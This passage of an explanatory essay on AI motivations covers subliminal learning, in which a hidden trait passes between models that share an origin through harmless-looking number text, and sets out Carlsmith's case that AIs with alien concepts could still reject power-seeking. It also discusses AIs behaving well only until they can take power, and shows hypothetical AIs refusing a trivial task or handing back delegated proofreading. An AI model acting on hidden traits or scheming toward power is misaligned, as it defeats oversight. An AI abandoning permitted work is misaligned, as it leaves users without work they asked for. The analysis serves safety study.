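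Nobody reading the numbers 285, 574, 384 would guess that their writer loves owls. The effect also mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different original models, which suggests that the numbers don't contain a hidden message about owls that any good reader could find.

A short calculation shows why the shared origin matters. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that gives the teacher its trait, and let $J$ describe how changes in the original model's parameters affect its outputs on the numbers. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One step of training that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where η is a small positive step size. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, take the product of the two changes:

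$$\Delta\cdot(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge0$$

The result is never negative, whatever the text is about. Imitating the teacher on any text tends to move the student's parameters in the same direction as the teacher's, so the student can acquire the trait too. If the student started from a different model, it would have a different $J$ and the argument wouldn't apply. The calculation covers only one small step and doesn't predict the strength of the effect. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version.

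The student's new trait is still one that people can describe. So subliminal learning is evidence that reading a model's training data is a poor way to predict what it will want, not that it will want something alien. But developers often train models on text written by other models, and if both models share an origin, checking that the text looks harmless isn't enough to rule out a hidden trait being passed on.

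### Safety without human concepts

Carlsmith thinks that AIs could be safe even if their motivations are quite alien. He disagrees with an argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his rough summary, it says that current training gives AIs a tangle of strange drives, that the world such an AI would most like is worthless to people, and that a superintelligence could create that world. He accepts that it would be a disaster if an AI reshaped the future according to slightly wrong values, but he doesn't want anyone to build an AI to do that job. He wants AIs that follow instructions and reject options for going rogue, and he expects this approach to tolerate more error.

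Carlsmith compares an AI that has to reject rogue actions to an image classifier. Classifiers sometimes fail on doctored pictures that wouldn't fool a person, so they probably don't recognize cats the way people do, but they're reliable enough for many uses. Using one to find the most cat-like image possible would be much riskier, because the search would select for the classifier's mistakes. He thinks rejecting rogue actions is more like recognizing cats than like searching for the most cat-like image.

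He also imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour in training. If honesty stops the first AI from lying its way to power, schmonesty may well stop the second. Two people might disagree about honesty in bizarre hypothetical cases and still both be trustworthy. The AI's concept only has to give the right result in the dangerous situations it actually meets, or at least not go catastrophically wrong.

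This is a good reply to anyone who thinks every mismatch is fatal. It is less comforting if the AI is also pursuing an ambitious goal, because it then has a reason to look for actions that are schmonest but not honest. Carlsmith recognizes this problem. If we block one route to power, the AI may find the nearest one that is still open. A commitment to honesty could also be too weak to outweigh a large gain, or so strong that the AI becomes useless for fear of saying anything false. He points out that these problems would also affect an AI with perfectly human concepts.

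Carlsmith also worries that alien motivations are harder to predict in new situations, and that they might lead an AI to behave well only until it has a real chance to take power. He thinks an occasional rogue AI would be manageable if most others still followed instructions and could help deal with it. That may be optimistic for copies of one model, which share the same concepts and could all fail in the same situation. He also calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives that nobody understands to make smarter-than-human AIs refuse power. He hopes earlier, less capable AIs will help researchers find a better way to build the later ones.

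### "Stop if it is not worth the effort"

An ordinary instruction shows how these problems can arise without any danger. Suppose that someone gives an AI the three tasks from earlier, proofreading 400 pages, solving an olympiad problem and counting the letters in a long word, and tells it to stop if a task isn't worth the effort. Let each success be worth 10 points. One AI charges itself 0.0001 points per token. Another ignores tokens but loses 20 points for a failure. Using the earlier token counts and chances of success, their expected scores are:

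| Task | A person doing it alone | AI that counts tokens | AI that counts failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofread 400 pages | probably stops | −7.1, stops | 9.7, continues |
| Solve an olympiad problem | depends on the person | 7.2, continues | 4, continues |
| Count the letters | continues | 6.0, continues | −2, stops |

The AI that counts tokens gives up on the tedious job and does the quick one, so it seems to understand the instruction. The AI that counts failures works through all 400 pages and then refuses a puzzle that takes a person a few seconds. An AI that counted neither would never have a reason to stop.

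An AI that understood human effort perfectly could still misread the user's instruction. It might predict that the user would give up on the proofreading, and so hand it back, even though the user delegated it because it was tedious. The user probably meant something like "stop if this is taking more time or money than the result is worth", which depends on the price of tokens, how long they are willing to wait and how much they need the result.

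It would be safer to name quantities that people can measure, such as "stop after 20,000 tokens, or if your chance of success falls below 50%". The token limit would end the proofreading after about 47 pages, so the user would notice straight away if it was too low. Software outside the model can enforce this limit even if the model has no concept of effort. The condition about success is harder to enforce because it relies on the model's own estimate.
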